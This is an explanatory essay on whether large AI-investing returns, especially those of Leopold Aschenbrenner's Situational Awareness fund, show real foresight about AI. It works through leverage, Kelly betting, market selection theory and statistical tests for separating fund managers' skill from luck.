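# Do investment returns show skill at forecasting AI?

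## What does it mean to say that returns prove foresight about AI?

Between 2024 and 2026, some investors made very large sums from artificial intelligence by buying shares in the companies that supply chips, memory, electricity and data centres, or stakes in the private laboratories that build the models. Many observers took those gains as a sign that the investors could see where the technology was going. They reasoned that investors profit by being right, so someone who has made a great deal of money must have been right about something important. Whether this holds matters because successful investors go on to advise governments and the public about AI, and their wealth gives their forecasts authority.

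Much of the argument concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, in June 2024 and started an investment fund named after it. In *Q&A with Tim* on 26 March 2026, the podcaster Tim Ferriss told listeners that he was no AI expert and that they should instead read Aschenbrenner, whom he called "someone who seems to be the Nostradamus of AI". In the show notes, Ferriss (2026) dropped "seems" and called him the "closest thing to an AI Nostradamus".

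Ferriss praised the number of "predictive hits" in the essay and did not mention the fund's returns. When a listener asked a few minutes later where a small investor should look, he discussed Google's parent company, Alphabet, and said he felt he had no advantage in public markets. Later writers quoted his praise of the essay alongside the fund's returns. The Free Press, looking back after the fund nearly collapsed that July, quoted him one paragraph below a reported gain of 1,000% in two years.

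The Tencent News writer 胡 (2026) reports in *15岁上哥大，24岁握200亿美金* that the rising returns served as proof of Aschenbrenner's story about AI, and that investors came to believe he had seen the future sooner than other people and knew what to buy for it. A week before his fund had to sell most of its listed shares, Pucker (2026), in *Das nächste KI-Wunderkind*, listed the names people were calling him: prophet, guru, wunderkind, stock hero and genius.

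Aschenbrenner had sceptics all along, and Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reported that critics thought him "more lucky than smart". But Son also wrote that the July losses put "the limits of Aschenbrenner's vision" on display. Inferring from a loss that an investor can't foresee AI's future is as weak as inferring from a gain that he can.

### Returns, funds and borrowed money

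A return is the gain or loss on an investment as a share of the money put in. Returns compound, so a series of large ones is easy to misread. Aschenbrenner's fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*) and lost 65% in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). A client with $100 in the fund on 1 January had $539 at the end of June and about $189 at the end of September, in line with the 88.5% gain the fund reported for the year to date. A client who put in $100 on 1 July had $35 at the end of September.

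A fund's size is different from its return. The podcast Limitless said Aschenbrenner had "transformed $1 billion into $4 billion in less than a year", and credited his "predictive essay". But funds also grow when clients put in more money, so this kind of growth partly reflects how many people already believed in the manager.

Judging a return requires a benchmark, which is what an ordinary alternative, usually a share index, would have earned over the same period. The excess return is what the investor earned above that benchmark. The choice of benchmark can completely change how good a return looks. According to Brown, South Korea's main share index, the Kospi, more than doubled in the year to 22 June 2026, so someone who doubled their money in Korean shares over that year earned no excess return relative to the Kospi.

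Two sorts of fund come up throughout the debate. A hedge fund pools money from wealthy people and institutions and invests it mostly in things that trade every day. It can borrow, and it can sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less. A venture fund buys stakes in young private companies and holds them for years. Nobody quotes a daily price for those stakes, so for most of a venture fund's life its returns are unrealised: gains on paper, which no sale has yet turned into cash. Given his subject, a venture fund looked like the obvious vehicle for Aschenbrenner. One of his investors told Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into...*, that he chose a hedge fund because he expected AI to change the whole economy, and thought that only the most liquid markets would let him profit fully from that.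 (The fund bought private stakes too, including a large one in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

Leverage is investing with borrowed money. A fund with $100 of its own that borrows another $100 holds $200 of shares. If the shares rise 20%, it gains $40, which is 40% of its own money before interest. If they fall 20%, it loses 40%. In general, a fund that holds L dollars of shares for every dollar of its own earns

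L × m − (L − 1) × i

where m is the return on the shares and i is the interest rate on the loan. At L = 4 a fall of 25% wipes out the fund. Son cited reports that Situational Awareness had used leverage of up to 400%.

### Four forecasts inside one claim

"He saw where AI was going" can refer to four different forecasts. Aschenbrenner made all four in his 24 November 2026 letter to investors, so the letter is a convenient example for distinguishing them.

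One kind of forecast is about capability, meaning what AI will be able to do and when. Aschenbrenner told his investors to expect "full-on superintelligence", AI well beyond human ability, in 2028. According to the Tencent technology writer 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, the fund's internal model forecasts that 2027 will bring between two and six years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three. Most people have forecasts like these in mind when they use the word "prophet". He had been making them since the fund began. Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, from June 2024, covered his case for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) by 2027.

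Other forecasts concern how much companies will spend on AI and how much customers will pay for it. In his November letter, Aschenbrenner forecast that the combined annualised revenue of the leading laboratories would exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027. In his 2024 essay, he forecast that investment in AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget by 2027. Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes the New Yorker's Stephen Witt, who counts the spending forecast among the predictions that have come true.

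An investor could forecast total AI revenue correctly and still be wrong about which companies will keep the profit. Railways and airlines are the usual examples of industries that changed the world but paid their shareholders badly. Aschenbrenner expects Anthropic to do well and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to lose the advantage that protects its margins. He also expects more than 400 of the large American companies in the S&P 500 to end up with limited value.

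The last forecast is of prices, meaning how much investors will pay for a given share and by what date. A share price already reflects other investors' expectations. When those expectations include a future event, traders say the market has priced it in, and the event may then move the price very little. Aschenbrenner understood this when he said on Patel's podcast in 2024, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." He was combining a forecast about AI with a forecast that other people had not yet understood it and soon would.

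Of the four forecasts, only the price forecast directly affects a return. The formula for a leveraged fund's return includes the change in prices, the amount held and the cost of borrowing, but no term for what AI can do. The other three forecasts affect a return only to the extent that they help to predict prices, and an investor can be right about them and wrong about prices, or the reverse.

Returns on the fund's Intel options arguably don't prove foresight about AI. Early in 2025 the fund disclosed about $459 million of Intel call options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price and can multiply in value when the shares rise. Intel's shares climbed that summer after the American government invested in the company, and Nvidia then took a $5 billion stake. Goldman reports that some observers asked whether this was skill or fortunate timing. A defender could answer that Aschenbrenner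 had argued for a year that Washington would come to treat AI as a matter of national security, and that support for a domestic chipmaker fits this argument. That may be true, but the options would have paid the same to someone with no opinion about AI.

Correct forecasts about AI can also fail to predict returns. In *AI #196*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes coming back from a holiday in November 2026 to find that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Meanwhile, the stock market had dropped so far that President Trump stepped in to get Nvidia's chief executive reinstated. Forecasting the proof to the week would not have helped an investor predict the drop. Similarly, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, shares fell in the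 July crash because investors had begun to doubt that the spending would pay off, even though the build-out Aschenbrenner had predicted was under way.

Readers can check the first two forecasts without looking at the fund. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reviewed the 2024 essay and found substantial support, as of 21 May 2026, for its predictions about technology and infrastructure. Most of its political predictions had either not come true or been contradicted by events. The fund's return cannot show this difference, because it is a single number and most of the political forecasts were not tied to a share price.

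### How much a good record should move anyone

A spectacular investment record supports a claim of skill only to the extent that the record is more probable if the investor has skill than if he does not. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the ratio is 1, the record is no evidence of skill, however high the returns. The odds of skill after seeing the record are the odds one would have given before seeing it, multiplied by the ratio.

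Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 investors have real foresight, and that 30% of those 100 earn fivefold on their money, compared with 1% of the other 900. That makes 30 winners with foresight and 9 without. A fivefold return therefore raises the probability that an investor has foresight from 10% to 77% (30 of 39). The likelihood ratio is 30, because investors with foresight are 30 times as likely to earn that return.

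Now suppose that the unskilled investors also held mostly AI shares while those shares soared, and that 15% of them earned fivefold returns. There are still 30 winners with foresight, but now 135 without it. Investors with foresight are now twice as likely as the others to earn fivefold returns, so the same return raises the probability of foresight from 10% to just 18%.

Brown makes this type of argument about the 439% half-year return. He does not deny that a trader with foresight could earn that much, but he says that "lucky fools who bet too much are far more common", so the return more likely came from one of them. He summarizes his view more harshly, saying that the structure of a trade (its size, time horizon and borrowing) "is what makes fortunes, not being right".

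How much a return proves also depends on the kind of foresight. The example assumed people who are good at all four forecasts. Suppose instead that the 100 can predict only what AI will do, and that, among investors who all hold AI shares, this raises their chance of a fivefold return from 15% to 18%. A fivefold return then raises the probability that an investor has this skill from 10% to about 12%. Yet this is the skill that Ferriss was praising and that a government would want in an adviser on AI.

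A good objection to comparing an AI investor only with other AI investors is that it ignores the decision to buy AI shares in the first place, which may have been the forecast. Prajan argues roughly this when he says Aschenbrenner succeeded "mostly because he was right about AI well before others were". If so, a benchmark made of AI shares subtracts the foresight we are trying to measure.

The figures above can show how strong the reply is. The 18% depends on the assumption that foresight is no more common among holders of AI shares than among everybody else. Suppose instead that all 100 investors with foresight bought AI shares, that only some of the other 900 did, and that nobody earned fivefold in any other way. If the 15% of unskilled AI holders who earned fivefold made up 1% of all unskilled investors, then 60 of the 900 held AI shares. Holding AI shares would then be strong evidence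 of foresight by itself, since 100 of the 160 holders, or 62.5%, would have it. A fivefold return would raise that figure to 77%, the same as in the broad comparison. With the same 15% success rate, the final figure would be 31% if half of the unskilled investors had held AI shares and 18% if all of them had.

The two sides disagree about how unusual it was to bet on AI, which depends on the date. In the summer of 2024, the bet was probably rare among professional investors. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote at the time that the world had not come close to "pricing in" what was coming. By June 2026, the bet was ordinary. Brown notes that South Korean households had by then borrowed a record 38 trillion won to buy shares, many of them in two memory-chip makers. He thinks a Seoul family that did this held the same trade as Aschenbrenner's fund.

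The belief behind the bet was already common inside the AI laboratories, though. An AI governance expert told Goldman that the essay repackaged what was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs". That doesn't make the belief less true, and a fund can earn a great deal by acting on a true belief that few other investors hold. But it weakens the case that the returns show personal foresight. If a person absorbed the belief from colleagues and would have bought AI shares whatever the evidence, his purchases reflect where he used to work rather than skill at forecasting.

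Decisions on which AI investors disagreed are stronger evidence of foresight, because comparing an investor only with other AI investors doesn't discard that evidence. The best example in Goldman's reporting is from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model and AI shares fell sharply. Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor, recalled that Aschenbrenner and his research director had already been following DeepSeek, judged the fall an overreaction, and bought while others sold. This is only one decision, and Duncan is not a neutral witness, since he had invested his own money in the fund and advises it. He added that Aschenbrenner "could yet be proven wrong".

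## Do markets make the better forecaster richer?

Economists have argued since the 1950s that competition moves money towards people who are right, and they can prove it under some conditions. This is the best general reason to count returns as evidence of foresight. If those conditions held for AI investing, an investor's wealth would be a fair measure of how good their forecasts were.

The argument began with firms. Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that an economy keeps the businesses that make profits, whatever reasoning led to those profits. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that firms which don't act as if they were maximising profits tend to lose resources. Later writers applied the idea to investors (Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Paul Cootner wrote in 1964 that traders who consistently forecast share prices better than average would accumulate wealth, which would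 give their forecasts more influence in the market and move prices closer to true values. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis.

Alchian also saw a limit to it, since one only has to beat one's actual competitors: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". An investor can get rich on mediocre forecasts if the people on the other side of his trades have worse ones.

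### When money works as a forecasting score

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over an unreliable private wire and can still bet at the original odds. Kelly asked how much the gambler should stake each time if he reinvests his winnings. The answer ties wealth directly to forecasting accuracy.

Take a question with a yes-or-no answer. One contract costs m dollars and pays $1 if the answer is yes. Another costs 1 − m dollars and pays $1 if the answer is no. The price m is then the market's probability of yes. A bettor puts a share a of his money into yes contracts and the rest into no contracts. (Buying both sounds odd, but one of each costs $1 and always pays $1, so matched pairs are just a way to hold cash.)

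If the answer is yes, his money grows by a factor of a/m. If it is no, the factor is (1 − a)/(1 − m). These factors compound from bet to bet, so the useful quantity is the average of their logarithms. A bettor who believes the probability of yes is p expects it to be

p × ln(a/m) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − m))

The best a is where the derivative, p/a − (1 − p)/(1 − a), equals zero, which gives a = p. He should therefore split his money in proportion to his beliefs. The price m does not appear in the solution, and as Kelly remarked, "the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!" The price still affects how much he has at risk, because it determines how many of his contracts cancel out.

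With a = p, each bet multiplies his money by the probability he gave to what happened, divided by the probability the market gave it. The logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome is his log score, a standard way to grade forecasts. So after any number of bets,

ln(final money ÷ starting money) = his total log score − the market's total log score

This holds for every possible run of outcomes. Over a long run, his average growth per bet approaches his expected log-score advantage over the market's odds. He grows rich if he is more accurate than the market by this measure and goes broke if he is less accurate.

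Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) showed in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that when everybody bets this way, the market price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. Each trader's share of the wealth changes just as Bayes' rule would change the probability that his forecasts are the right ones. So if a Kelly bettor's money has grown fivefold, what happened was five times as probable under his forecasts as under the market's. This likelihood ratio compares his forecasts with the market's, not skilled investors with unskilled ones.

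A score like this has two advantages over a list of published predictions. It counts the investor's bad bets as well as the good ones, and it gives him no credit for forecasting what everyone already expected.

Whether accuracy leads to profit depends on how people bet, though. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) examines why forecasters can beat a prediction market on accuracy and still lose money. Across thousands of archived forecasts made by AI systems, only the kind of betting rule that turns scores into stakes reliably converted accuracy into profit. An AI agent that used the rule with $200 of real money on the prediction market Kalshi earned about 24% in a month, which is encouraging, but a month is a very short test.

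Returns also depend on the other traders, as Alchian said. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) graded election forecasters by the profits of a hypothetical trader who believed their forecasts. Using FiveThirtyEight's model, the trader earned 58 cents per dollar against Kalshi's prices in House districts, but only 5 cents in Senate races, where the contracts had forty times as much money in them. The House sample is too small to rule out a fluke, but even if the difference is real, it probably doesn't mean that FiveThirtyEight was ten times as good at forecasting the House. A return measures a forecaster's accuracy relative to the market's, so it can be high in a thinly traded market because the prices are bad.

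### Staking too much

Suppose a bettor can bet repeatedly at even odds on an event whose true probability is 0.6. If he believes the probability is 0.6 and follows Kelly's rule, he puts 60% of his money on yes and 40% on no, which is equivalent to betting 20% on yes. His average log growth is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.02, so his money grows by about 2% a bet.

Another bettor believes the probability of yes is 0.8 and stakes 60% of his money on it. His average log growth is 0.6 × ln 1.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or about −0.085, so his money shrinks by about 8% a bet. He is right that yes is the better side, and each bet has an expected profit of 12% of his money. He still loses money over time because each loss takes 60% of what he has, and he then needs a gain of 150% to recover.

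Here is what various stakes do to $100:

| Stake on each bet | Belief that justifies it | After three straight wins | Average growth per bet | After 100 bets, 60 of them wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | $133 | 1.5% | $450 |
| 20% | 0.60 | $173 | 2.0% | $749 |
| 40% | 0.70 | $274 | −0.2% | $78 |
| 60% | 0.80 | $410 | −8% | 2 cents |
| 100% | 1.00 | $800 | total loss | nothing |

Overbetting means staking more than the true odds justify, and staking twice the right amount is enough to stop the money growing. But three straight wins happen 22% of the time, and after them the overconfident bettor has 4.1 times his starting money while the accurate one has 1.7 times. A ranking of many such bettors by wealth after three bets would have no accurate ones at the top, because 1.7 times is the most an accurate bettor can have.

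The log score would be just as misleading after three bets. Someone who thinks each bet has a 0.8 chance of winning gives three wins in a row a probability of 51%, while someone who thinks the chance is 0.6 gives them 22%, so the overconfident forecaster has the better record so far. He stays ahead only while he wins more than about 71% of his bets. He has about a 17% chance of still being ahead after 10 bets, 5% after 50 and 1.5% after 100.

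Returns depend on a bettor's stakes, so they measure the accuracy of his beliefs only if his stakes follow from those beliefs. Someone who correctly believes the probability is 0.6, but stakes 60% because he likes risk, gets the same results as the bettor who believes it is 0.8. Caution can also hide errors. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount is equivalent to staking the full amount after moving one's belief part of the way to the market's. So a bettor who wrongly believes 0.8, but cautiously stakes a third of the Kelly amount, stakes 20% and earns exactly what the accurate bettor earns.

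*Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets* (Blume, 2011) gives an extreme case in which a bettor has a 2/3 chance of doubling his stake each day for 50 days, and otherwise loses it. Staking everything every day gives him the highest expected wealth, 1.77 million times what he started with, but his chance of having any money left is less than two in a billion. Staking a third of his money each day typically leaves him with 17 times what he started with.

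### What Blume and Easley proved

Unlike Kelly's gambler, who has an unusual goal and spends nothing, ordinary investors spend some of their money and differ in how much risk they like. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that selection for accurate beliefs still works among such investors if markets are complete, meaning that for every possible future event people can trade a contract that pays out if it happens. In the long run, whether a person keeps any share of the economy's consumption then depends only on how accurate his beliefs are and how patient he is, not on his attitude to risk.

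Their 2007 survey explains why. Over a long enough time, two people with different beliefs disagree about almost every possible history. Each is willing to give up everything they would own in the histories they think impossible, in exchange for more in the ones they think possible. Someone with correct beliefs therefore ends up with the wealth in the history that happens.

Patience matters because people who spend less have more left to invest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two in a single number for each trader:

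survival index = ln(patience) − inaccuracy

In the simplest model, patience is the share of wealth a trader keeps invested each period. Inaccuracy is the expected log score he loses by using his own probabilities instead of the true ones. A trader's index rises with patience and falls with inaccuracy, and any trader whose index is lower than someone else's eventually loses everything to the others.

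A bettor who believes a probability is 0.8 when it is 0.6 has an inaccuracy of about 0.105. That is a large disadvantage, but he can make up for it by saving more. If he keeps 95% of his money invested each period and the accurate bettor keeps 85%, the overconfident one ends up with everything. Someone who believes 0.62 has an inaccuracy of less than 0.001, so he needs to save only a tenth of a percent more than the accurate bettor. Bettors lose a lot from large errors, but small differences in spending can outweigh small errors.

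The theorem fails when markets are incomplete. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives an example in which two equally patient traders start with the same wealth and can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One trader knows this, and the other wrongly believes it triples their money. The optimist saves more because he expects a higher return, and since both earn the same actual return, he pulls ahead. After ten periods, the accurate trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth. He can't profit from knowing the true return because no contract lets him bet on doubling against tripling.

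Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but the problem is general. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, proved that in incomplete markets some wrong beliefs allow a trader to survive, however patient or impatient traders are. This is because when there are fewer contracts than possible outcomes, many different beliefs lead to exactly the same trades. If a trader with one of those beliefs survives, so would a trader with any of the others.

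Even in complete markets, the better forecaster doesn't always end up richer. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey shows that in a fast-growing economy, a less accurate trader can end up with everything if he minds less about spending unevenly over time. An investor who expects superintelligence presumably expects very fast growth too, so he is forecasting a world in which the theorem may not hold. Dindo and Massari (2019), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, found that when traders with opposite biases each give enough weight to the market's view, both can keep a share of the wealth indefinitely, even though the market's view is more accurate than either of theirs. An investor in such a market can therefore stay rich for a lifetime with beliefs that are less accurate than the market price.

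### How long selection takes

These results are all about the very long run. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) put realistic numbers into a model where some investors are wrong about the economy's growth rate. When all investors had the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs eventually lost out, but the process was "excessively slow". When preferences differed even slightly, an investor whose beliefs were persistently and substantially wrong could come to dominate the market.

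Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, simulated a market of value investors, trend followers and traders who bought and sold more or less at random. They ran it for 200 years, and large shifts in wealth between the groups were still taking more than a century. They also give a rule of thumb for how long an outsider must wait to confirm that one strategy beats another. It uses the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The number of years is roughly

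(s ÷ d)²

where d is the difference between the two annual Sharpe ratios and s is how many standard deviations of confidence one wants. American shares have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5. Confirming that an investor is 0.1 better, at two standard deviations, takes about 400 years.

The same arithmetic applies to Kelly's accurate bettor. His log wealth grows by an average of 0.02 per bet, but each bet moves it about 0.2 above or below that average. He needs nearly 390 bets before his expected gain is two standard deviations above zero. Beygelzimer and colleagues ran a simulation that shows how badly wealth can rank forecasters before then. They gave 100 bettors equal money and different fixed beliefs about an event whose true probability was 0.5. After 15 rounds the event had happened ten times, and the richest bettors were those who believed its probability was about two thirds.

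An edge of 0.1 is small, and early AI investors claimed a huge one, which would show up faster. To stand out at two standard deviations within two years, an investor needs a Sharpe ratio about 1.4 higher than the market's, or nearly four times that of American shares. Some may have managed it. But this calculation assumes that returns in different periods are independent and come from the same distribution, and those assumptions fit two years of a single boom poorly.

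### Does AI investing meet the conditions?

The theorem assumes that investors can buy contracts on the event they disagree about, and AI investors mostly can't. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 60% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028 and everybody else thinks 10%. In a complete market, he could buy a contract for 10 cents that pays a dollar if he is right. In practice, someone would have to judge whether superintelligence had arrived, his money would be tied up for two years, and the payout might not mean much to him once superintelligence existed. If he bet that AI would wreck the financial system, he couldn't collect even if he was right.

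So he buys shares in chipmakers and power companies instead. People who expect superintelligence in 2028 buy those shares, as do people who expect steady demand from ordinary businesses or generous government subsidies. This is Coury and Sciubba's problem of different beliefs leading to the same trade. When the shares go up, all of these people get rich, and we can't tell from their returns which of them understood AI. Like Blume and Easley's optimist, an investor who expects too much of AI and never sells will end up richer in a rising market than one who expects the right amount and sells a little each year to live on. Unlike the accurate trader in Blume and Easley's example, the sceptic can sell AI shares short, but a short sale is a bet on the price, not on the date of superintelligence.

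Polymarket, a large prediction market, lets people bet on when things will happen, though mostly on matters other than AI. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) analysed 9.3 million trades there and split the profits into those from knowing whether an event would happen and those from knowing when. More money changed hands over timing, $836 million against $662 million. Of the accounts with timing profits on at least five events, an estimated 1.4% to 3.8% had real skill at timing. That skill persisted, since 22.5% of the accounts that stood out in the earlier half of the events also stood out in the later half, compared with 9% of the others. So some people can earn money by forecasting dates, but very few of those who profit have the skill, and identifying them takes a record over many separate events.

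An AI investor bets on few separate events. He may own thirty shares, but if they rise and fall on the same news, he has made something closer to one bet. His forecast of superintelligence can be tested only once. Suppose the 10-cent contract existed, investors staked according to their beliefs, and superintelligence arrived on time. An investor who gave it 60% would have six times his money, and one who gave it 99% would have almost ten times. When a single question comes out yes, the most extreme believer always makes the most, and his overconfidence could lose him money only on other questions.

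The theory also relies on the world repeating itself. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) studied traders who start with a list of possible models of the world and learn which fits best. Such a trader survives if the true model is on his list. Otherwise he eventually loses everything to traders who use a simple learning rule and no model, even if his best model is only slightly off. A trader with the right list can still do badly if the world switches from one model to another after he has nearly ruled the new one out. An investor who got rich by having the best model of AI in 2024 could do badly in the same way when conditions change, and it's hard to believe that anyone's list in 2024 covered everything that AI might do.

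An investor's stake may not match his beliefs. For shares, the Kelly stake is roughly the yearly return that an investor expects above the interest rate, divided by the variance of the returns. If a basket of AI shares has a standard deviation of 40% a year, its variance is 0.16, so an investor who expects to beat the interest rate by 16% a year should invest all his money and borrow nothing. The Kelly stake reaches $4 of shares for every dollar of his own, about the highest leverage that reports attributed to Aschenbrenner's fund, only if he expects to beat the interest rate by 64% a year. Aschenbrenner may have expected that, given his 2024 remark about a 100-fold gain. But an outsider who sees only the return can't tell whether the stake came from a forecast or from a taste for risk.

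Many AI investors can't follow Kelly's rule. Kelly wrote that his theory needs a bettor who can reinvest his profits and vary his stakes, and a venture fund can do little of either while its gains are unrealised. He described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected payoff, however unlikely it is to win, so his total winnings would be weak evidence of how accurate his probabilities were.

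## Could luck or recklessness produce the same record?

An investor who makes a fortune in two years may have foresight, or may have taken large risks and been lucky. Outsiders usually see only the returns. They can use statistics to work out how often an investor with no skill would do as well, if they know the length of the record and how many other investors they could have picked instead.

### How long a record has to be

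The information ratio is an investor's average yearly excess return divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A fund that beats its benchmark by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points, has an information ratio of 0.5.

To judge whether the average could be luck, statisticians divide it by its standard error, which is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years. The result is the t-statistic, and it simplifies to

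t = information ratio × √years

Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of at least 2, which a fund with no skill reaches about 2.3% of the time. A fund's t-statistic is, on average, its information ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a fund with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to average 2, and a fund with a ratio of 1 needs four. Scholl and colleagues' rule of thumb is the same formula solved for time. Even after that many years, half of such funds will have a t-statistic below 2.

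Using daily returns doesn't reduce the number of years needed to tell skill from luck. A year has about 250 trading days, but the average excess return is about 250 times smaller over a day than over a year, while volatility is only about 16 times smaller. The extra observations just offset this lower ratio of return to volatility.

The formula applies to huge returns too. If a fund doubles the size of all its bets against the benchmark, the average and the volatility of its excess return both double, so their ratio stays the same. But borrowing can produce a good ratio without any skill. Suppose a fund borrows enough to hold $2 of a share index for every dollar of its own. On average, it beats the index by the index's return minus the interest rate. Its information ratio is therefore the index's own Sharpe ratio, about 0.5 for American shares, which is enough to make the fund look skilled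 after 16 years.

Researchers account for borrowing by estimating alpha, the return left after subtracting what the fund's exposure to the market would have earned. A fund that holds double the index has an alpha of zero. For an AI fund that borrows, the closest equivalent is a comparison with a basket of AI shares bought with the same amount of borrowing. But buying AI shares may have been the forecast, and this comparison would leave out the return from that choice.

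### Choosing the winner afterwards

The 2.3% figure applies to a fund that someone chose before seeing its returns. Out of 1,000 funds with no skill, about 23 will meet the threshold, and journalists will write about those. The best of the 1,000 will typically have a t-statistic of about 3.2.

One remedy is to raise the bar until even the luckiest of the 1,000 would probably miss it. Keeping the chance that any of them clears it down to 5% takes a t-statistic of about 3.9, and the wait gets much longer:

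| Information ratio | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 61 |
| 1 | 4 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Over two years, an investor would need an information ratio of about 2.8.

That bar would reject many skilled investors, but the ordinary bar of a t-statistic above 2 would let in many lucky ones. If 50 of the 1,000 funds have skill, with an information ratio of 1, about 25 of them would pass the ordinary bar after four years, along with about 22 of the 950 unskilled funds. After only two years, about 14 skilled funds and 22 unskilled funds would pass.

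It's hard to know how many funds to count, because nobody has a list of everyone who made a large bet on AI between 2024 and 2026. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021) shows why this matters with a simple picture in which some people have a certain feature, some don't, and each either succeeds or fails. Someone who looks only at the successes may find the feature everywhere and still not know whether it helps, because the failures may have it just as often. In the same way, a list of rich investors who believed early in artificial general intelligence doesn't show that the belief made them rich, unless we also know how many believers lost money.

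Aschenbrenner has a partial defence here. His essay made him well known in June 2024, before his fund had a record. Anyone who singled him out then was testing one investor, so they can use the ordinary bar of 2. The defence doesn't apply to people who first heard of him because his fund had gained 1,000%. It is also weaker if several other AI forecasters were famous in 2024 and we have since forgotten the ones who did badly.

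### Searching thousands of mutual funds for skill

Economists have tried hardest to separate luck from skill among managers of mutual funds, which are open to ordinary savers and mostly hold listed shares. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French published a well-known test in 2010, using the monthly returns of 5,238 American funds from January 1984 to September 2006.

The researchers estimated how the funds' results would look if no manager had any skill. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its returns, which kept its real ups and downs but set its alpha to exactly zero. Then they made an artificial history by drawing months at random, with repeats, and estimated all the alphas again. Doing this 10,000 times gave them the range of results that luck alone would produce. If the best real funds had clearly beaten the best funds in the artificial histories, some managers must have had skill.

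Fama and French found little sign of skill among active fund managers after costs. They expected a portfolio of cheap index funds to do about as well as a portfolio of the top 3% of active funds and better than the rest, according to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*. When they added the funds' expenses back, they found some skilled managers and some unusually bad ones.

Cochrane, in *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes*, admires this method because it can detect that skilled managers exist without anyone having to guess what they have in common. He also says its drawback is that it doesn't reveal who they are.

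Fama and French drew the same months for every fund because funds tend to get lucky together. Suppose there are 1,000 unskilled AI funds, and half the variance of each fund's excess returns comes from AI shares as a group and half from its own choices. On average, 23 of them will clear a bar of 2, but about two will if AI shares only match the broad market, and about 200 will if AI shares beat it by two standard deviations. So after a boom we should expect many impressive records even if no investor had foresight.

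Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated how many funds were skilled. They used each fund's p-value, which is the chance that a fund with zero alpha would have a result at least as far from zero as that fund's. Funds with zero alpha have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the p-values of funds with real alphas, good or bad, cluster near 0. Nearly all the funds with high p-values therefore have zero alpha, and counting them gives an estimate of the total number of zero-alpha funds.

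For example, if 300 out of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.6, which is 40% of the range, then about 750 funds have zero alpha. About 19 of those 750 (2.5%) will look significantly good by luck. If 25 funds look that good, only about six of them are likely to have skill.

Barras and colleagues applied this to American funds from 1975 to 2006 and estimated that 75% had zero alpha after expenses. They found a significant number of skilled funds before 1996 and almost none by 2006. LeCompte's *Filtering the Luck Out of Mutual Fund Performance Data* summarises a 2008 draft of the Barras paper, which covered 2,076 funds and put the skilled share at 0.6%. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues ran two versions of the artificial-history test on British share funds in *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (2017). Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck in one version, and all of them failed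 in the other.

These tests miss a lot of real skill, though. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, simulated funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% a year, and the method of Barras and colleagues labelled 65% of them as having zero alpha. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, showed that the Fama-French test can fail to find skill even when some funds earn large risk-adjusted returns, and that an older test, by Kosowski and colleagues, finds skill far too often when there is none.

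Skill is hard to distinguish from luck because the t-statistic of a fund's alpha grows only with the square root of the number of years. If a fund has an alpha of 2% a year and its returns vary around the benchmark by 6% a year, its information ratio is a third, and it needs 36 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

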